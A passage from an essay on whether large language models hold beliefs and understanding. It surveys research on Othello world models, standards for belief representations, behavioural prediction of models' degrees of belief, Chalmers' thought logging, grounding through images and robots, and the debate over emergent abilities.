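*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes this as evidence of an internal model of something outside the program. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) is more sceptical. It tests which assumptions guide a trained model when it learns a new task from a few examples. Two Othello boards can have different discs but allow the same next moves. A model that works with the whole board should treat them as different, but the models tended to group boards by which next moves were allowed. Similarly, a model trained on the paths of planets predicted them well but showed no bias towards Newton's laws when it had to learn about forces.

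These results are compatible. The Othello model has states that track the discs and affect its moves, but when it learns something new, it seems to rely mainly on the features that its original training rewarded. The model therefore has much more than a list of which moves usually follow which, but less than a player's understanding of the board.

Dennett's dummy predicates also apply to the model, because its states would fit a board with discs or anything else that followed the same rules. *MetaOthello* (2026) varies the rules so that the same list of moves leads to different boards, which shows that the moves alone don't determine the position.

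### Four standards for belief

Tracking discs on a board falls far short of believing that Paris is in France. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that an internal state of a language model should meet, each to some degree, before we call it belief-like.

The first standard, accuracy, requires the state to mostly mark true sentences as true in areas where we would expect the model to know the answer. The second, coherence, requires a model that counts "Paris is in France" as true to count "Paris is not in France" as false, and to give the same result when a sentence is reworded. The third, uniformity, requires the model to mark truth in the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers. The last, use, requires the state to help determine what the model writes.

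Early probes did badly. One set identified true sentences with more than 80% accuracy on a collection of common facts stated without the word "not", but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences in earlier work. The probes had apparently found something that only correlated with truth in the first collection. There was also weak evidence against uniformity, since the pattern that marked truth seemed to differ between positive and negative sentences about the same cities. The evidence on use was better, because changing a supposed marker of truth could change whether the model called a statement true.

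Probes have improved since then. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a probe on plain factual statements and tested it on statements in a chat format. The probe ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time in one model and 99% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. But according to the paper, such a probe may detect how likely or coherent a statement sounds rather than whether the model believes it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little of the exact coherence that probability theory requires, and recommends measuring how far a model departs from it. People aren't perfectly coherent either, so this doesn't rule out that models have beliefs.

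### Predicting what a model will do

Dennett's theory suggests testing instead whether ascribing beliefs to a model lets us predict what it will do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models this way. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in a game of deception is secretly the "werewolf", and which way a social science experiment turned out. They asked each model 16 questions about every case. Some questions were about how likely something was, and others called for a decision or offered a bet.

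Suppose a model gives a patient a 25% chance of having the disease. It should then accept a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not, because the average gain is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points. It should refuse a bet that wins only two points, which would lose 0.25 points on average. If it is told to order a test whenever the chance is above 20%, it should order one, but not if the threshold is 33%.

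For each case, Smolin and Wilder used some of the model's answers to infer a single number, its degree of belief, and used that to predict the remaining answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time. They still worked well when the kind of question or the subject area was new. Weaker models were less predictable and often gave inconsistent answers when the same choice was presented as a bet instead of an instruction. Adding a second number for each case didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

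This is some of the best evidence for McCarthy's and Dennett's way of talking about machines. A plain thermostat would score even higher, though, because the bend of its strip predicts nearly everything it does. A high score shows that a system's behaviour is consistent, but doesn't show that much thought lies behind it. The language models differ from the thermostat in that one number connects many different decisions, including kinds that the researchers hadn't used to work out the connection.

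The trend also doesn't isolate the effect of computing power. More capable models usually use more computation, but they also differ in their data and training methods.

It is also unclear what has the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about the same case several times and give a probability after each attempt. About half the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning the model had followed. If these are beliefs, some exist only within a single conversation, while others are common to every copy of the model.

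### What would a log of thoughts contain?

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that understanding what a model represents requires more than finding the concepts inside it. A model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. Researchers also need to know whether the model represents something as a fact or a goal. He therefore proposes "thought logging", an automatic record of what a system takes to be true, how confident it is and what it is trying to do.

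In one experiment, researchers altered an older model, GPT-J, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which looks like drawing a conclusion from a belief. But the model made the connection in only one direction. When given a sentence beginning "Rome has a tower called", it didn't complete it with the Eiffel Tower, though a person who really believed the tower was in Rome could easily have done so.

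Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Chalmers points out that this text can be an incomplete or inaccurate log of what led to the answer.

He also returns to the thermostat, which he thinks plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal, although it may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. He calls such states "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. Researchers can therefore look for them in language models without first deciding whether the models have minds, but finding them would leave Searle's question open.

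### Adding pictures and robots

Language models that also learn from images come closest to the thermostat with more sensors. If meaning requires contact with the world, they should do better than models trained only on text, especially on words for things we see and touch.

In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues asked language models to rate about 4,400 words on features such as how strongly a thing involves sight, smell or hand movement, and compared the ratings with those of several thousand people. The models agreed with people most on features that don't depend on the senses or movement, less on sensory features, and least on movement. Models that had learned from images were closer to people on features related to vision.

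An earlier study by Raja Marjieh and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, found less benefit. They asked models to predict people's similarity ratings for pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other sensations. Models trained only on text did surprisingly well and recovered the circular arrangement of colours. GPT-4, which was also trained on images, showed no particular advantage on the visual questions.

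Text evidently contains much information about how things look, because people who can see wrote it. Learning from images adds something, though less than one might expect. Neither study isolates the effect of images, because the models that had learned from them also differed from the others in size and training. Matching people's ratings is also only indirect evidence of meaning, since a text-only model could improve its score by training on more descriptions of lemons.

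Google's PaLM-E (2023) combined a language model with images and data from robots. Training it on data from several robots and ordinary pictures made it better at planning a robot's actions than training it on one robot's data alone. But the smallest version lost about 87% of its ability to generate language during this training, while the largest lost about 4%. So extra inputs can damage a system that lacks the capacity to absorb them, much as Dennett expected when he said a new sense would require vastly more complicated machinery inside.

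These results don't refute Searle's answer to the robot reply, because he never denied that a camera could improve a robot's performance. They are relevant to symbol grounding, though. If a model can learn so much about colours from text alone, then it can acquire states that correspond to things without sensing them directly, although the people who wrote the text had sensed them.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

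*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, lists tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then did much better. Some readers took this as a sign that adding more of the same can produce something new.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If it gets credit only when the whole answer is right, its score is p⁵.

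| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

The first column improves steadily, while the second stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed jumps in one large collection of tests came from two measures, one of which gave credit only for an exact match. They also chose measures that made image-recognition programs seem to acquire abilities suddenly.

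That didn't settle the matter. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models perform no better than chance until their general skill at predicting text passes a threshold, even when researchers use a measure that gives partial credit. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had found an abrupt change inside models during training. Within a short period, parts of the model began working together to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. The model's ability to use earlier text improved sharply at the same time. Models with only one layer of processing didn't develop this mechanism, because it needs one layer to use the results of another.

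Some of the jumps therefore came from the scoring method, but at least one change was real. That change supports the distinction between the two kinds of complexity, because it happened when existing parts of a model of fixed size became connected in a new way. None of this shows where thought begins. A model whose accuracy on a sum rises from 3% to 95% has become more reliable, and the table shows that this can happen without a dramatic change inside the model.

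### What a sceptic can accept

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the common argument that a language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict the next word. A sceptic can accept the results of these experiments and still make this argument, but Herrmann and Levinstein say it confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and some of them did so partly by finding out what was true. The Othello model is a small example, since it learned to track discs only because that helped it predict moves.

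Searle's position doesn't depend on that argument. He could say that the model's states are about discs only for the researchers who built the probe, just as the symbols in his room are about hamburgers only for people who read Chinese. The experiment with altered discs makes this harder to defend, because the altered state changes the model's moves whether or not anybody reads the probe. But he would reply that a state can cause moves without meaning anything. A more powerful probe couldn't settle the dispute, since both sides could agree on everything it found.

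Ross's argument is even harder to test, because he thinks no physical fact could show that a machine adds. Dretske's account is easier to apply, since researchers have records of how a model learned and can check whether a state came to guide its output because of what it indicated. They would still have to persuade others that this is what gives a state meaning.

Experience is harder to test for than thought. Chalmers considers a log of conscious states as well as one of thoughts, and says that logging conscious states would require a scientific theory of how physical or computational states give rise to consciousness. Asking the machine is no substitute for such a theory, because a thermostat with a language model inside could say that it felt cold, and describe the feeling well, after learning from millions of sentences by people who were cold.
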